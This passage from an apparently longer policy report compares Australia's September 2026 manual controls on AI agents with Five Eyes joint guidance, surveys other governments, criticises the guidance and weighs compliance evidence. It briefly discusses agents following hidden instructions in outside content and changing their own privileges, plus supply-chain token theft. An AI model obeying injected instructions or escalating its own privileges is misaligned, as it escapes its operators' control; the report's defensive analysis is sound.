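Contracts extend the controls to private companies. Mallesons says that suppliers such as cloud hosts and recruitment firms must apply the relevant parts of the framework where a contract, deed or direction requires it, and that government tenders increasingly include such clauses. A ten-person software firm selling an invoice agent to a department could have to meet ASD's controls, even though no statute mentions agents and the framework does not otherwise cover the firm.

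Legislation could reach operators of critical infrastructure more directly. The Australian government has proposed giving ministers more powers to direct them. The company directors' institute AICD (2026) objected in a submission that ministers had never used their existing powers, as far as it understood, and that one of these was already very broad. The institute has an interest in limiting the powers because its members would have to obey the directions, but if the existing powers have never been used, it is fair to ask what new ones would add.

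### From a recommendation to a control

In September 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) added 44 controls to its manual, seven of them specifically about AI agents. ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) shows how it rewrote parts of the May advice for assessors. The table compares the May advice with the September changes on four points.

| | Joint guidance | September changes to the manual |
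|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | No such limit, but a register records each agent's business purpose |
| Access | The minimum for the task, with a check at each request | The minimum set of tools, and no more than both the user's rights and the task allow |
| Human approval | Before high-impact actions | Before sensitive or high-impact actions |
| Suppliers | Trusted registry, approved versions, SBOMs | Pinned packages, and an administrator's consent for outside applications |

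The September changes leave out the low-risk rule, the most prominent advice in the joint guidance. This may be because the manual already relies on an authorising officer to decide which risks are acceptable. A department could therefore disregard the joint guidance by deploying an agent for sensitive work with its officer's approval, and still meet all seven new controls.

The manual is more exact about access. It recommends limiting each tool call to what is permitted by both the access rights of the person who invoked the agent and the authorisation for the agent's particular task. This is nearly the intersection rule from the section on least privilege, and it has the same gap for agents that start work without a user's request.

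The register must list each agent's owner, identities, credentials, tools, permissions and data. After a compromise, staff could use it to see within minutes which keys to revoke, information that an SBOM alone would not provide.

The control on human approval became stricter. ASD previously recommended that AI applications flag risky actions for approval, and it let each organisation define "risky". It now recommends that applications require approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. A department can no longer meet the control by writing a short list of risky actions, but someone must still decide whether an action such as changing a supplier's phone number counts as high-impact.

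Several of the new controls on suppliers match attacks described earlier, though ASD doesn't link them to those cases:

- Tokens should work only on the device that received them. If Salesforce had enforced this in 2025, the thieves who copied Drift's tokens could not have used them from their own computers.
- Only an administrator should be able to connect an outside application through OAuth, and someone should review these connections at least every six months. This would reduce the number of products like Drift that hold a company's tokens.
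- Software builds should be reproducible, meaning that anyone can rebuild a release from its stated source code and get the same file. A rebuild from LiteLLM's real code should not have matched the harmful October release, whose build records named a lookalike project.

ASD recommends that organisations treat outside content as untrusted throughout and prevent it from overriding system instructions, access rights, tool permissions or approval requirements. An assessor would struggle with this control on agents because, although ordinary code can protect the last three, no product can guarantee that a model will never follow a hidden instruction instead of its operator's. A department that claims to meet the whole control is either relying on limits outside the model or overstating its compliance.

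Australia has published separate guidance on government use of agents. It emphasises human oversight, auditability and governance throughout a system's life, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*.

### Other governments

The six agencies agreed on one text, but each government decides who must follow it. New Zealand's approach is close to Australia's. In its own advisory on frontier AI, NCSC-NZ also tells government entities that they do not need the most advanced models to stay protected. The entities' immediate priorities include checking that they comply with New Zealand's information security manual. Both governments have so far relied mainly on general security rules, though Australia has moved further towards rules for agents with its September controls.

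A government can impose AI security rules on private companies through procurement, without waiting for legislation, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions does with its suppliers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated on 9 April 2026, is meant to make security controls consistent across the department and its suppliers. It combines advice with requirements, which it marks with the word "must". The update came three weeks before the joint guidance, so it is not evidence that the department has adopted the agencies' advice.

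CISA can issue binding directives to US federal civilian agencies, but it released the joint guidance as advice. MeriTalk reported that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, presented the document as support for adopting AI securely. The think tank FDD (2026) had argued in March that existing frameworks do not fully cover the national-security weaknesses that agents introduce, and that the question for the US government was how to deploy agents, not whether to. The joint guidance covers much of how to deploy them, but it gives federal agencies no rule on when to refuse an agent, only the low-risk advice.

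South Korea's Internet and Security Agency, which is outside the group, published a manual on threats to language models on 7 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Internet and Security Agency issued AI security threat response manual* classifies it as cyber-security regulation, but that label alone does not show that companies must follow it. The manual focuses on language models in general, while the joint guidance is mainly about what happens once a model can act.

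### Criticisms of the joint guidance

The most practical criticism of the guidance is that it makes many recommendations without ranking them by priority. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the guidance as 30 pages long. The parts on design, development and deployment contain 71 recommended practices, not counting the part on operation. The list on third-party components has 11 practices, and it gives avoiding persuasive language in tool descriptions the same standing as stopping agents from changing their own privileges. If agents can change their own privileges, an attacker could gain control of the payment system.

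If one person needed a day to assess each of the 71 practices, the work would take about 14 weeks. A bank could divide it among several teams, but a company with one IT administrator would probably do the easiest items first, which may not be the ones that prevent the most harm.

ASD labels the document as content for government, large organisations and infrastructure, so it could argue that the document was never meant for small companies. The NCSC's list of eight steps is far more manageable for a small business, though it isn't ranked either. ASD has also done some of the sorting itself, since an assessor can work through its seven new controls much faster than 71 practices. But those controls are in a manual with many hundreds of others, where a small company is unlikely to look for them.

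The agencies' reasons for caution suggest why they avoided a ranking. In the passage that ASIS International quotes, they warn that privilege escalation, unexpected behaviour, dependencies between components and gaps in accountability can interact unpredictably, and that the combined risks become harder to contain as agents gain authority. If they are right, a company that applied only the top five items on a list might leave open a weakness that makes those five fail. This is a good reason to use several layers of protection, but a weaker reason not to say where to begin, because an organisation has to apply the layers in some order. For example, removing an agent's right to approve payments takes minutes and limits the loss from almost every kind of failure, so it should come well before any work on the wording of tool descriptions.

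The guidance also includes little about cost. This gap matters most for approvals and monitoring, which a company pays for every day the agent runs. An agent that saves a clerk two hours a day but needs 90 minutes of review saves only 30 minutes, before counting the cost of the model. The agencies ask organisations to consider simpler alternatives, and a realistic estimate of running costs would often strengthen that advice.

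Some of the recommended controls are out of reach for most buyers. ASD and its partners suggest interpretability tools, which try to show what inside a model led to an output, for observing the reasoning behind an agent's decisions. They also describe those decisions as opaque. A company using a hosted model usually cannot run such tools because it does not have the model's weights. Other practices, such as training agents in simulated environments, are for developers. The agencies helpfully label each part by audience and acknowledge gaps in security tools for agents, but they do not mark which individual practices a buyer could carry out today.

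Supporters value the agreement behind the document more than its detail. Mayer Brown notes that it is the first cyber-security guidance from the Five Eyes countries specifically on agents. In *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, Forrester stresses the combined authority of six national agencies and expects organisations to adopt the advice beyond the high-impact systems it is aimed at. Forrester gains from wider adoption because it is promoting AEGIS, its own framework for carrying out the advice. Still, a company that operates in London, Sydney and Toronto benefits from a single text, and its security staff can cite five governments when a manager wants to give an agent broad access to save time.

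### Whether organisations follow such advice

There seems to be no independent count of how many organisations follow the joint guidance. The best evidence on what a mandate adds comes from a different requirement in Australia, which ordered 106 government entities to appoint a chief AI officer by July 2026 and "strongly encouraged" others to do the same. Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026) reports the results.

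| | Entities | Confirmed an appointment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required to appoint | 106 | 104 | 98% |
| Corporate entities, only encouraged | 74 | 18 | 24% |

The gap of 74 percentage points probably overstates the mandate's effect, because entities in the second group did not have to report their appointments and some may have made one without reporting it. However, the timing supports the idea that compulsion mattered, as the number of appointments across both groups rose from 56 to 113 in the last two weeks of June, just before the deadline.

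One of the two entities that missed the deadline had been created that day. Naming an existing member of staff is much easier than giving every agent its own identity, so a similar order on agent security would probably produce lower compliance. Compliance would also be harder to verify. Entities under the PSPF report on themselves each year, according to the Department of Home Affairs, and iTnews notes that the national auditor has criticised agencies over basic protections that the framework already required. A department can report that it has a register of agents, but only an inspection would show whether the register is complete.

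Evidence on whether people follow older advice is discouraging. Least privilege has been standard guidance for about 50 years, yet almost all the GitHub workflows in the study cited earlier had more privileges than they needed. In Black Duck's vendor survey, far more teams wanted human review than had a formal process for AI coding tools, which suggests that agreeing with a recommendation is much easier than carrying it out. Experience of attacks may change habits faster than advice does. On the rough estimates given earlier, the share of LiteLLM installations that automatically took the newest version about halved between the March and October attacks.
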